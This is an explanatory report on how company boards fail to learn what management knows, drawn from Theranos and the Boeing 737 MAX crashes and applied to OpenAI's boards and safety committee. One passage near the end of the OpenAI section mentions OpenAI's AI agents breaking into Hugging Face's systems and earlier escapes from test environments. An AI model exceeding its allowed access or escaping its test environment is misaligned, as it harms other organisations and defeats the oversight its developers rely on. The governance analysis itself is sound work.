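# Board information failures at Theranos, Boeing and other firms, and what they show about oversight of OpenAI

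## How directors learn what is happening inside a company

A board of directors is legally responsible for a company or nonprofit organisation. The directors choose the chief executive, approve the largest decisions, such as a merger or a sale of stock, and oversee the managers who run the organisation day to day. *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the lawyers Michael Peregrine and Robert Louthian and the governance scholar Charles Elson, describes the chief executive as the board's delegate, whose performance the directors must monitor no matter how valuable he or she is.

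Most directors have little firsthand knowledge of the company they monitor. A typical board meets a handful of times a year, its members have careers elsewhere, and often the chief executive is the only director who works in the company every day. Directors therefore judge managers largely on material those managers prepared. No board can avoid this dependence entirely, because a board that gathered all its own facts would become a second management. But it can make sure it has several sources of information, including some that do not pass through management.

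### The usual routes

Directors' quickest source is the chief executive, who talks to the chair between meetings and usually opens each meeting with a report. The chief executive knows more about the business than anyone else, but few people have a stronger motive to describe it favourably.

Directors also learn from board papers, the packet of accounts, forecasts, proposals and risk summaries that staff send out before a meeting. Managers write these papers and decide what goes on the first page and what goes in an appendix. A packet can run to hundreds of pages, so it may contain a serious fact that no director notices.

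Committees are small groups of directors that each handle one subject. Most large companies have committees for audit, pay and nominations, and some with dangerous products add one for safety. Committees are useful partly because they meet on a schedule. If a safety committee meets every quarter, a manager has to report to it every quarter.

Internal auditors are employees who check whether the company's own procedures work. They are most useful to a board when their head reports to the directors and can meet them without managers present. Staff complaint lines let any employee go around their superiors, but are much less useful for this if a manager receives the complaints. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the audit committees of listed American companies to provide a confidential channel for employees' complaints about accounting. The requirement does not cover complaints about product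 safety.

Outside auditors are similarly limited, because an accounting firm tests the financial statements, not whether an aircraft or a blood analyser works. OpenAI has begun to try something closer to a technical audit. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that will examine its models and safeguards from the inside. The assessors can receive source code, monitoring data and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the access as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised. It is too early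 to count these assessors as an independent source of information for the directors.

Finally, regulators can inspect a company, demand its documents and sue it. A regulator's letter gives directors an account that management did not write, provided they read the letter itself and not a manager's summary.

### Four failures

When a company gets into serious trouble, people often say that the board did not know, which can describe quite different situations. Suppose a company makes gas boilers for houses, and a valve in its newest model sometimes sticks and lets carbon monoxide into the room. The directors never order a recall. There are at least four possible explanations, and each calls for a different remedy.

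One is *false reports*, in which management tells directors things that are untrue or leaves out facts that would change their judgement. The boiler company's head of engineering sees 3 of 40 valves stick in testing but tells the board that the valve passed. The directors need a check that does not depend on her, such as an outside laboratory that reports to them, or a fellow director who asks for the raw results and can interpret them. A new safety committee would not help by itself, because it would hear the same false statement from her.

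A *missing reporting channel* means that no committee, schedule or rule exists to bring a given risk to the board. Nobody at the boiler company lies, but the directors have committees for accounts and pay, the agenda covers sales and costs, and the engineers assume that the directors would ask about valves if they wanted to hear about them. A simple repair is to make safety part of a committee's remit, set dates for reporting, and write down which events managers must report. Peregrine, Louthian and Elson drew this lesson from OpenAI's troubles of 2023, arguing that its board needed a mechanism by which executives would report on AI safety. An expert director is a poor substitute for such a mechanism, because he might notice that a report is missing but cannot interpret one he never receives.

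*Facts that stop below the board* are harder to deal with, because the official arrangements may look sound. Employees or managers know of a problem, but it reaches directors late, understated or not at all. Suppose the boiler company does have a quarterly safety report. Its repair technicians log eleven stuck valves, but a regional manager files them as installation errors because a product fault would count against his budget. Two winters later, the directors read about "a minor warranty matter". The chief executive may have known no more than they did, and if so, replacing him for dishonesty would not fix the problem. The company needs changes at lower levels: fixed thresholds above which managers must report a fault whatever they think of it, internal auditors who sample the repair logs, a complaint line that ends with a director, and directors who talk to technicians.

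The last possibility is an *unheeded warning*, in which directors receive a sign of serious trouble and do not act on it. A coroner writes to the boiler company's chair about a death. The directors note the letter in their board papers and move on to the sales forecast. More information would not have saved anyone in this version, because the directors already had enough. They may have failed to understand the letter, trusted the chief executive to deal with it, or disliked the cost of a recall. The remedies therefore concern the directors' independence, their competence, their power to stop a product, and the personal consequences of doing nothing. Courts impose some of those consequences through the duty of oversight, which requires Delaware directors to try in good faith to set up a reporting system and to heed what it shows.

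These failures are not always clearly distinct. Whether the board received a false report or the facts stopped below it depends on what the person briefing the directors knew. The head of engineering gave a false report if she knew about the eleven valves and left them out, but if the regional manager kept them from her, the facts stopped below the board. One failure can also make another more likely, since a problem stalls more easily in middle management when no rule requires anyone to pass it on. The distinctions still matter, because a board that misdiagnoses its failure will probably spend money on a fix that leaves the cause in place.

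### OpenAI's two boards and its safety committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it has had two main bodies, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation and a business called OpenAI Group. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a company that must advance a stated mission and consider interests beyond those of its stockholders. The two bodies share the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work at least as well as people) benefits all of humanity.

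When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation's control comes from a special class of stock rather than the size of its stake. This stock gives it the sole right to appoint the Group's directors, as well as a right to remove them. Other stockholders can also remove directors, but only by a two-thirds vote, and no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) identifies these terms in the Group's certificate of incorporation. The statement comes from Not For Private Gain, a critics' campaign whose authors include a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups.

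The boards of the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group consist mostly of the same people. The advocacy page *OpenAI Report Card* counts eleven Foundation directors, and nine of them also sit on the Group's board. Two financial executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards in 2026. The two Foundation directors who are not on the Group's board, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, attend it as nonvoting observers. Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano, who researches AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and is also on the committee.

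OpenAI says one reason for the overlap is to avoid "fragmented governance", while critics worry about divided loyalty. The legal scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that directors who sit on both boards would find it hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits. Because of the overlap, most of the Foundation's directors learn whatever the Group's board learns at the same moment, which would not be true of two separate boards. But the Foundation adds very little as an independent check, because a manager who misled the Group's board would, in the same meeting, mislead nine of the eleven Foundation directors who supervise it.

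The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and its powers rest partly on agreements with two state attorneys general, who supervise charities. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). In October 2025, both offices agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for commitments from OpenAI. Under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee oversees the whole enterprise's safety and security practices in developing and releasing models. It can require safeguards, and can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Foundation and the Group also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over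 the Group's actions on safety and security.

On safety and security issues, the Group's directors and the members of the committee must consider only the mission, not the financial interests of stockholders, which they may weigh on other matters. The scope of this rule depends on what counts as a safety and security issue, and Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly explained how it decides this. OpenAI also has not published the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority.

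Altman or someone he designates, rather than the committee, ordinarily decides whether to release a model, after an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, as Stokel-Walker describes. The committee can step in. Not For Private Gain reports that Kolter testified in a 2026 trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, and that on many other occasions its requests for more data had held a model back. His testimony is evidence that the committee's power exists in practice as well as on paper. It also shows how much the committee relies on data that the company supplies.

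Most of these commitments cover what directors may do once they have information. The mission-only rule and the power to halt a release are, on paper, strong remedies for ignored warnings. But the Foundation has some incentive in the other direction, because it receives extra shares if the Group's share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years, and Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards speed.

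The provisions for getting facts to the directors are weaker. Kolter may attend every meeting of the Group's board and its committees, and he receives all the information the board regularly receives, plus anything further it receives on safety. If managers don't tell the board about an accident, he won't learn of it through these rights either. Another clause in the California Attorney General's memorandum could be more useful. It requires OpenAI Group to give the Foundation free access to its research, models and employees, so far as the Foundation reasonably needs them for its mission, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. A committee member could use that clause to question engineers directly, without waiting for a manager's summary.

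The campaign Not For Private Gain considered it unrealistic for part-time directors alone to oversee a company with thousands of employees. In September 2026 it found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the business. The memorandum sets no deadline for managers to tell the committee about an accident and does not list the kinds of accident they must report. The unpublished contract or resolution may contain such rules.

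Christiano adds expertise to the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government, so he can read a technical safety report critically. However, his government post will not give him a separate source of information about the company, because the OpenAI Foundation announced that in that role he would recuse himself from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Like the other directors, he will depend largely on people inside OpenAI for information about its models.

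The attorneys general have their own sources of information about OpenAI. California's office can meet the Group's senior managers every quarter and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. ITPro reported that the state sued OpenAI in November 2026.

Some of the four failures may already have occurred at OpenAI. The directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 accused him of not being consistently candid with them, which is a complaint about false reports. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about earlier escapes from OpenAI's test environments. If it had not, either there was no channel for reporting them to the board or the facts stopped at a lower level. If it had, the directors may have failed to act on a warning. Outsiders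 can determine only part of this because OpenAI does not have to publish much about its governance. Lawsuits and investigations have since revealed much more of what directors heard at Theranos, Boeing, General Motors and Wells Fargo.

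## Theranos: eminent directors who could not check what they were told

Theranos was a Californian company that claimed to have built a small machine for testing blood. Elizabeth Holmes founded it in 2003, when she was 19, and promised that a few drops from a fingertip would replace vials drawn from a vein. Investors once valued the company at $9 billion. Its directors included former cabinet secretaries, senators and military commanders, and people often cite it as an example of a board picked for fame instead of knowledge. Theranos is weaker evidence than it seems for the usual lesson that a company needs directors who understand its product, though that advice is reasonable.

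### What Theranos sold

The U.S. Attorney's Office summarised the fraud in its *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023), filed in answer to Holmes's appeal. According to the brief, Holmes and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, the company's president and her romantic partner, told investors from 2010 to 2015 that a single Theranos machine could run any test a conventional laboratory ran, and more accurately. In fact the machine never ran more than 12 types of test. When Theranos began testing customers of the pharmacy chain Walgreens in September 2013, its scientists had not validated (shown to be reliable) any test for patients on any version of the device. The company ran most tests on other manufacturers' analysers, and hid this from Walgreens and investors.

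Some patients received false results, including a woman with a healthy pregnancy whose test indicated that she was about to miscarry and another customer whose test indicated HIV. By July 2015 Theranos had stopped using its own machine. Holmes also misstated the company's finances. In December 2013 she told PFM, an investment fund, that Theranos had earned more than $200 million from the armed forces and drug companies, when it had no revenue in 2012 or 2013.

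The brief is one side's argument for upholding Holmes's conviction. But a jury had already found that she defrauded investors, and Holmes conceded several of the facts on the witness stand, including that Theranos never used its newest device, the "minilab", on a patient's sample.

### The ten outside directors

In the autumn of 2015, ten people sat on the board alongside Holmes and Balwani.

| Director | Career |
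|---|---|
| George Shultz | Economist, former secretary of state |
| Henry Kissinger | Scholar of diplomacy, former secretary of state |
| William Perry | Mathematician, founder of an electronics company, former secretary of defence |
| Sam Nunn | Lawyer, former senator |
| James Mattis | Retired Marine Corps general |
| Gary Roughead | Retired admiral |
| Richard Kovacevich | Former chief executive of Wells Fargo |
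| Riley Bechtel | Chairman of the construction company Bechtel |
| Bill Frist | Transplant surgeon, former Senate majority leader |
| William Foege | Epidemiologist, former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention |

Fortune (2015) complained that six of the directors had no medical or technology experience and were 80 years old on average. The average fits if the six are Shultz, Kissinger, Perry, Nunn, Mattis and Roughead, though the description would be unfair to Perry, who had started and run a technology company. A Theranos spokesperson replied that the board also had an epidemiologist and a nationally recognised physician, meaning Foege and Frist, so some directors did know medicine. Fortune also found no one with formal training in accounting or auditing, a gap that later accounts of the board mention much less often.

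Holmes used her directors for more than technical advice. Mattis had no medical background, and he testified that she wanted him to teach her about leadership and team building, according to The Independent's *Trump's ex-defense secretary testifies in Elizabeth Holmes trial*. Theranos paid him $150,000 a year, and he invested about $85,000 of his savings in the company. Holmes also used the board's reputation when seeking investors, according to Fortune (2025).

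The SEC (2018), the federal agency that polices securities fraud, identified Holmes as both chief executive and chairman in its complaint against Balwani. Fortune (2016) reported that, from at least late 2015, she and Balwani also acted as the board's two-person executive committee. Such a committee usually acts for the directors between meetings, and both of its members already knew what was wrong.

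### What the directors heard

The best evidence comes from Mattis, who testified at Holmes's trial on 22 September 2021. He met her in 2011, while he was a serving general, and joined the board in 2013. MassDevice reported that when he visited headquarters that year, he saw the Theranos analyser but none of the commercial machines.

At James Mattis's first board meeting, in October 2013, Holmes told the directors that her machine could do more than 2,000 tests and that ten of the fifteen largest drug companies had "comprehensively validated" it. KTVU's *Former Secretary of Defense James Mattis testifies in Theranos trial* reports that this impressed him because, with respected third parties vouching for the machine, he did not have to take Holmes's word for it. But he was still taking her word that the companies had validated it. Pfizer and Schering-Plough, two of the companies whose validation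 she claimed, had never endorsed the machine. Holmes admitted at trial that she had put drug companies' logos on reports that Theranos wrote.

The same thing happened with the press. A court report that the blog *CRIMINAL CAPITALI$M* (2021) reposted describes a board meeting that featured a Wall Street Journal article calling Theranos's methods faster, cheaper and more accurate than conventional ones. This matched what Mattis already believed. According to the prosecutors, Holmes had reviewed and approved the article before publication. The directors therefore had what looked like confirmation from two outside sources, but both were repeating Holmes's claims.

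Much less is known about what the directors asked. Shultz and Roughead gave sworn depositions in 2017, after an investor sued the company in Delaware. According to BenefitsPRO (2017), both acknowledged that they had not confronted Holmes about allegations that Theranos was using existing equipment, because they believed her claims. "I didn't probe into it," Shultz said. "It didn't occur to me."

Mattis testified that he and other directors were surprised to learn in 2015 that Theranos was using competitors' machines, Dark Daily reported. John Carreyrou of the Wall Street Journal had made this public on 15 October that year. "I couldn't see why we were being surprised by such fundamental issues," Mattis told the jury, according to KRDO. A former director has an interest in saying that the chief executive misled him, and the jurors had to decide whether Holmes had defrauded investors and patients,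 not her board. But his account of what she told the board closely matches what documents show she told Walgreens and PFM.

Until October 2015, then, Theranos was largely a case of false reports. After the Journal article that month, every director knew of the allegation and could investigate it. In January 2016 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which regulates blood laboratories, sent Theranos a 121-page report after its inspectors found deficiencies that put patients in "immediate jeopardy". Balwani left in May, but Holmes remained chief executive until 2018. Mattis stayed on the board for more than a year after the article. CNN (2017) reported that he resigned from it and several other boards in December 2016, while preparing to become secretary of defence.

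### People who asked questions

Two people close to the board had become suspicious much earlier. Avie Tevanian, formerly Apple's chief software technology officer, was a director in Theranos's early years. You Exec, a publisher of book summaries, gives a short secondhand account of how he left. Tevanian went back through the company documents he had and found serious inconsistencies and constant staff turnover. He took this to the chairman, Donald Lucas, who told him to consider resigning. A co-founder was then selling his shares for 82% less than investors had paid in the previous round, and when Tevanian decided to buy them, Theranos threatened to sue him. He gave up on the purchase, wrote to Lucas urging him to tell the other directors about the problems, and resigned.

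Tevanian was a software engineer who knew no more about blood chemistry than most of the later directors. He noticed the trouble by comparing documents, which Kissinger or Nunn could also have done.

Tyler Shultz, the grandson of Theranos director George Shultz, joined the company in 2013 and worked directly with its machine. In early 2014 he wrote to Holmes about failures in quality control, in which a laboratory tests its machines on samples whose correct results it already knows. A colleague, Erika Cheung, raised similar concerns with company leaders. Tyler left that year and also took the matter to his grandfather. Carreyrou recounts in *Bad Blood* (2018) that George Shultz listened to him but believed Holmes.

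The warning was harder for George Shultz to judge than it looks in hindsight. His grandson was a young employee in his first months on the job, and Holmes had an answer for everything. Even Cheung's evidence was open to dispute. Under cross-examination she agreed that she mostly ran experiments for others to analyse, and that unresolved quality-control failures kept results from going out to patients, according to the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Erika Cheung Testimony & Transcripts*. But George Shultz could have insisted that someone from outside the company examine the quality-control records, without deciding for himself who was right. At least one director therefore had a warning some eighteen months before the newspaper article and did not heed it.

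Holmes conceded at trial that the CMS report vindicated Tyler Shultz's and Cheung's concerns about quality control. In 2015, when she and Balwani worked out that both were sources for Carreyrou, she tried to silence them with threats of lawsuits.

### Would experts have found the fraud?

The usual argument is that the Theranos directors lacked expertise and that experts would have found the fraud, so companies with complicated products should appoint experts to their boards.

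Frist and Foege knew medicine, but none of the ten directors had made a career of running clinical laboratories or designing diagnostic machines. A surgeon orders blood tests and acts on the results, which is a different job from judging whether an analyser gives the same result twice for the same sample.

The evidence on whether experts would have found the fraud is mixed, but several did. Pfizer found a Theranos report "not believable" and told Holmes it had no foreseeable use for the device, and Schering-Plough was dissatisfied with the report it received. Inside the company, multiple scientists resigned before the Walgreens launch because Theranos was about to use unreliable machines on patients. Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory director, repeatedly raised concerns with Holmes and Balwani and resigned in November 2014.

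But Theranos also fooled people who should have been hard to fool. At a demonstration in August 2013, Walgreens executives believed a Theranos device was testing their blood, but Theranos was using another company's machine. PFM submitted two pages of questions about what the technology could do and was told that it had no limitations. Holmes cited an evaluation by Johns Hopkins in her appeal, but according to prosecutors, Johns Hopkins had relied on information from Theranos and never validated the device. In 2013 she directed regulators along a route through the laboratory that passed only third-party machines.

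Most of the experts who saw through Theranos had worked in its laboratory or for drug companies that did business with it, so they had some basis for comparison. The experts it fooled depended on Holmes for their facts. A laboratory specialist on the board might have received the same material as Walgreens, in which Holmes had strengthened the conclusions and added drug companies' logos. She would probably have asked better questions than Kissinger, and perhaps demanded the raw data. That is a good reason to want her on the board, but it is far from proof that she would have found the fraud.

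Directors could have made other checks without special knowledge. Theranos promised Walgreens that it would draw blood from a vein for fewer than 10% of customers, but the figure never fell below 40%. A director who spent a few afternoons in the stores could have seen how often staff did this. PFM's managing partner noticed when they drew his own blood from a vein, but Holmes and Balwani assured him that the Theranos device had still run the test. Any director could have given blood at Walgreens and at a hospital on the same morning and compared the results, or called Pfizer to ask whether it had validated the machine. Kovacevich, who had run one of the country's largest banks, could have asked the head of finance for the previous year's revenue.

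Mattis's military expertise did not stop Holmes from making false claims about the military while he was on the board. She told investors in 2013 and 2014 that the US military was using her device to treat soldiers in Afghanistan and Iraq and on medical helicopters. Mattis, who had overseen US operations in the Middle East until March 2013, confirmed at trial that none of this had happened. But the prosecutors' examples of this claim are all statements to investors, so he may never have heard it or had a chance to correct her.

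An expert director who discovered the truth would still have had to persuade the others, and Tevanian's experience suggests that she might have failed. Holmes could also have avoided the risk by choosing an expert who would not look closely. When Theranos needed another qualified laboratory director after Rosendorff resigned, it hired Balwani's dermatologist, who visited the laboratory twice and worked for the company for about ten hours that year. A company could just as easily satisfy a rule requiring a specialist on every board by appointing one who did little work.

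The next laboratory director, Kingshuk Das, had held an equivalent post at the University of California, Los Angeles. He arrived in December 2015, studied the regulator's findings and told Holmes that the machine was producing errors. Theranos later voided every patient result it had reported from its own device. Like Rosendorff, Das was an expert with full access to the laboratory. The main difference was that in Das's time CMS was threatening to act and federal rules required a response.

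Theranos is therefore weak evidence that boards should appoint experts, and stronger evidence that they should let directors check facts for themselves and protect those who object. This matters even for boards that already have specialists, as OpenAI's safety committee does, because specialists can still be given inaccurate information.

### A founder who could replace the board

A company's directors can dismiss its chief executive by majority vote, but stockholders elect the directors, so someone who holds most of the stockholders' votes can usually replace the whole board. Holmes held most of the votes at Theranos. The SEC announced in *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018) that she had agreed to give up "majority voting control" to settle its charges. Carreyrou put her voting power at 99.7% in *Bad Blood* and explained that a December 2013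 resolution had given her 100 votes for every share she owned.

Shares with extra votes can give a founder nearly all the votes in a company. If she owns 50 of its 100 shares, and each of hers carries 100 votes while the others carry one, she has 5,000 votes and everyone else together has 50. The outside directors at Theranos could have voted to dismiss Holmes, but she could then have removed them and reappointed herself. Carreyrou reports that George Shultz, when asked about the board's deliberations, said the directors never took votes because there was no point.

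The directors' lack of voting power largely excuses their failure to remove Holmes, but not their failure to question her. Delaware law, which governed Theranos, gives every director a right to inspect company records for purposes related to the job, regardless of voting power. Directors can also refuse to approve a sale of stock, take a complaint to a regulator, or resign and say why. The threat of resignation would have been unusually powerful at Theranos because Holmes was using the directors' names to raise money. If Shultz, Kissinger and Mattis had resigned together in 2014, investors would have wanted an explanation. But the directors could use this leverage only if they were willing to embarrass her.

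An episode from years before Holmes acquired the 100-vote shares suggests that her voting control was not the whole problem. According to *Bad Blood*, two of her executives warned the directors in 2008 that she had exaggerated the company's expected revenue, and the directors decided to replace her as chief executive. She talked them out of it at a meeting that lasted about two hours, and within weeks she had dismissed both executives.

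Unlike at Theranos, the chief executive of OpenAI does not appoint the directors of the business. The OpenAI Foundation does, so a director who does not question management cannot give a founder's voting control as the reason.

### Consequences

A jury convicted Holmes in January 2022 of three counts of wire fraud and one of conspiracy, all involving investors. Judge Edward Davila sentenced her to 135 months in prison, and she began serving it in May 2023. In *USA v. Holmes*, an opinion by Judge Nguyen (2025), the federal appeals court upheld her conviction and Balwani's, along with an order that they repay $452 million. The court amended the opinion that December but again affirmed the convictions.

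Davila reduced Holmes's sentence to 123 months in March 2026. Holmes is due to move to a halfway house in August 2027 (Faheid, 2026, *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year*) and to complete her sentence in February 2030. She has asked President Trump to shorten her term, and the Justice Department still listed the request as pending on 10 October 2026, according to OK! Magazine's *What Is Elizabeth Holmes Doing Now?* (2026). A commutation would leave her owing the restitution, but a pardon would cancel it (Voreacos, 2026, *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump to shorten prison sentence for Theranos fraud*). Balwani, whose sentence is nearly 13 years, has asked the Supreme Court to review his conviction, according to Law360's *Balwani Takes Theranos Conviction Challenge To Justices*.

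The outside directors faced few consequences. The SEC charged the company, Holmes and Balwani, and criminal prosecutors charged only the two executives. Shultz and Roughead had to answer questions from an investor's lawyers under oath, and the press mocked the board for years, but no outside director is publicly known to have paid damages. Mattis became secretary of defence in January 2017, a little over a month after he left the board.

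## Boeing: no regular safety reports to the board before the 737 MAX crashes

Theranos's directors heard a great deal about their company's product, much of it false, but Boeing's directors seem to have heard nothing about the 737 MAX's flight-control software before the first crash. Two of the airliners crashed less than five months apart, killing 346 people, after the software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Stockholders then sued the directors in Delaware. In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn (2021) quoted a concession by Boeing's lawyer, who did not think anything in the record suggested that the board had heard about the software before the first crash.

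Ignorance is a much weaker excuse for what the board did after the first crash, because a newspaper described the software two weeks later and directors discussed the article with the chief executive.

### How the software contributed to the crashes

Boeing was in a hurry to develop the 737 MAX because its rival Airbus had announced a fuel-efficient airliner, the A320neo, in 2010. A new aircraft could have taken a decade, so Boeing put larger engines on its existing 737. The engines sat differently on the wings, which made the nose tend to rise too far in flight. Boeing corrected for this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

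MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. This violated a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requirement, according to a fact sheet from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020). Boeing first designed MCAS to act only when both the sensor reading and the G-force were high. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing changed it to work at low speeds as well, after which a high reading from the one sensor was enough to trigger it. If that reading was false, MCAS pushed down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally, and could do so again each time the pilots corrected it.

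*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reconstructs both accidents. The day before the first crash, a Lion Air mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor that gave false readings. MCAS activated on the next flight, but a third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, told the crew to use the cutout switches to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but not the use of the switches, so the next crew did not know what had saved the aircraft.

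On 29 October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose of Lion Air 610 down more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines 302, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board.

### Allegations that never went to trial

Most of what is publicly known about the board comes from the stockholders' derivative suit. Before filing their complaint, the stockholders obtained more than 44,100 Boeing documents through books-and-records requests, and Zurn relied on many of these when she allowed the suit to proceed. But at that stage a judge must accept properly pleaded allegations as true and draw reasonable inferences in the plaintiffs' favour. Zurn also inferred that no documents helpful to the directors existed beyond those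 Boeing had produced.

The directors' lawyers complained that she had often written as if the stockholders had already proved their case. In Abrams and Shindel's *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* (2021), they asked her to state that she had made no findings of fact. The parties settled, so the allegations were never tested at trial. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022) dates from February 2022.

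The following account of the board therefore consists of allegations, though Boeing's own papers support many of them. Those papers are incomplete. For example, Boeing fully redacted a four-page legal memo, partly about Lion Air, that the directors reviewed in December 2018.

### What reached the board before the first crash

From 2011 to August 2019, Boeing's board had five standing committees, for audit, finance, pay, special programmes, and governance and nominations. None of their charters mentioned aircraft safety. Several US airlines, including Delta and Southwest, had safety oversight at board level. One Boeing director who retired in 2011 said the board had no tools for overseeing safety.

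The Audit Committee came closest to being responsible for safety, because it dealt with risk in general. Its papers mostly covered financial risks, such as whether Boeing had enough cash and parts to build the 737 MAX quickly. According to Zurn, the committee never mentioned the aircraft's safety between the start of its development and its grounding in 2019. Boeing also had an annual process, called Enterprise Risk Visibility, that collected the main risks from every business unit and reported them to the committee and then the full board. But Boeing used it mainly to report production and financial risks.

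Aircraft safety was not a regular item at full board meetings either, and the directors often met without discussing safety of any kind. When they did discuss it, they often heard about injuries to factory workers. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive and chairman, sent the directors a monthly summary of Boeing's business and its competitors. He first included safety figures on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash, and even those covered lost workdays, injuries and near misses.

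When the board approved the 737 MAX in August 2011, no director asked how larger engines might affect safety, according to three people who attended the meeting. The directors asked about engine options, the schedule and penalties in customers' contracts. They then authorized James McNerney, the chief executive at the time, to settle the final specifications and to build and deliver the aircraft without coming back to the board.

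Employees could take safety concerns to Boeing's internal Safety Review Board. It consisted of mid-level managers, including the chief pilot and senior project engineers, and had no way of reporting to the directors. The Audit Committee did not review complaints about product safety, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not require it to.

At the hearing, Zurn asked Boeing's lawyer for an example of the directors telling managers what safety information they expected. The lawyer could not point to anything in writing, but argued that managers brought safety issues to the board when they thought the issues deserved its attention, and that this practice amounted to a protocol. If that was the practice, managers decided what the directors would hear about safety, and the directors had no way to notice an omission.

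The board had good reasons to start discussing safety regularly before 2018. The FAA grounded Boeing's 787 Dreamliner in 2013 after a series of battery fires, and in 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle FAA cases about quality and safety. The Audit Committee answered the FAA's questions about the batteries, but the board still did not make safety a regular subject.

### What engineers and managers knew

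Several people at Boeing had noticed parts of the problem. In 2013, engineers proposed adding a feature from the Dreamliner that could detect false readings from the sensor, but managers rejected it because of the cost and the extra pilot training. In late 2015, an engineer asked whether a single sensor failure could make MCAS misfire. Boeing's safety analysts later found that a misfire could be catastrophic if the pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. But they assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, which made a dangerous failure seem almost impossible.

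The House committee's staff found that the ten-second scenario had come up in a test by a Boeing pilot, and concluded that Michael Teal, the aircraft's chief project engineer, had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. Even the manager responsible for the design therefore lacked some of the facts that a report to the board would have needed. According to the trade publication AirInsight (2020), the staff concluded that Boeing had either dealt inadequately with internal concerns about MCAS or dismissed them. The staff worked for the committee's Democratic majority, so their report is not neutral, but it draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews.

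In November 2016 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot, texted a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" in a flight simulator and that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. He kept pressing the FAA to leave MCAS out of its report on pilot training. Boeing wanted existing 737 pilots to be able to switch to the new model after a course on a tablet, because simulator sessions would make the aircraft more expensive for airlines. The FAA's final report, in July 2017, did not mention MCAS. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud charges in 2022.

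In August 2017, Boeing discovered that a warning light did not work on most of its new 737 MAXs. The certified design required the light to come on when the two sensors disagreed, but because of a software error, it worked only if the airline had bought an optional $80,000 display. At least 80% of the 737 MAXs delivered lacked a working warning light, including both that crashed. Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers until after the Lion Air crash.

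Other complaints were about the factory. In the summer of 2018, a senior manager at the plant in Renton, near Seattle, warned that he would hesitate to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft. In July the test department wrote to senior executives that pressure over production schedules was reducing safety margins. The director of employee relations forwarded the letter to Greg Hyslop, Boeing's chief engineer, but described it as mainly a request for better pay and benefits. Describing a safety warning this way can keep it from reaching the board.

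The stockholders alleged that none of these complaints reached the directors. Not all of the complaints were warnings about MCAS, however. The Renton manager was worried about exhausted workers and rushed assembly, whereas the flaw in MCAS was in its design.

### The 132 days between the crashes

Muilenburg first wrote to the directors about Lion Air on 5 November 2018, a week after the crash. His half-page email explained who was investigating and mentioned a damaged airspeed indicator. He told them Boeing believed the fleet was safe, and did not mention MCAS. The next day, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about what could happen if a sensor failed, which also did not mention MCAS. On 7 November, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described an "unsafe condition" and required new instructions for pilots. Muilenburg warned his finance chief that changes to the flight manual must not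 delay deliveries.

The directors' lawyers defend the week's delay. Abrams and Shindel point out that the aircraft had crashed into the sea off Indonesia, so Boeing had to wait for the Indonesian authorities to recover data. They add that on 10 November Boeing sent every operator of the aircraft a message describing MCAS. Given the wait for data, Muilenburg may not have known much on 5 November, which makes his first email easier to excuse, but not his later messages.

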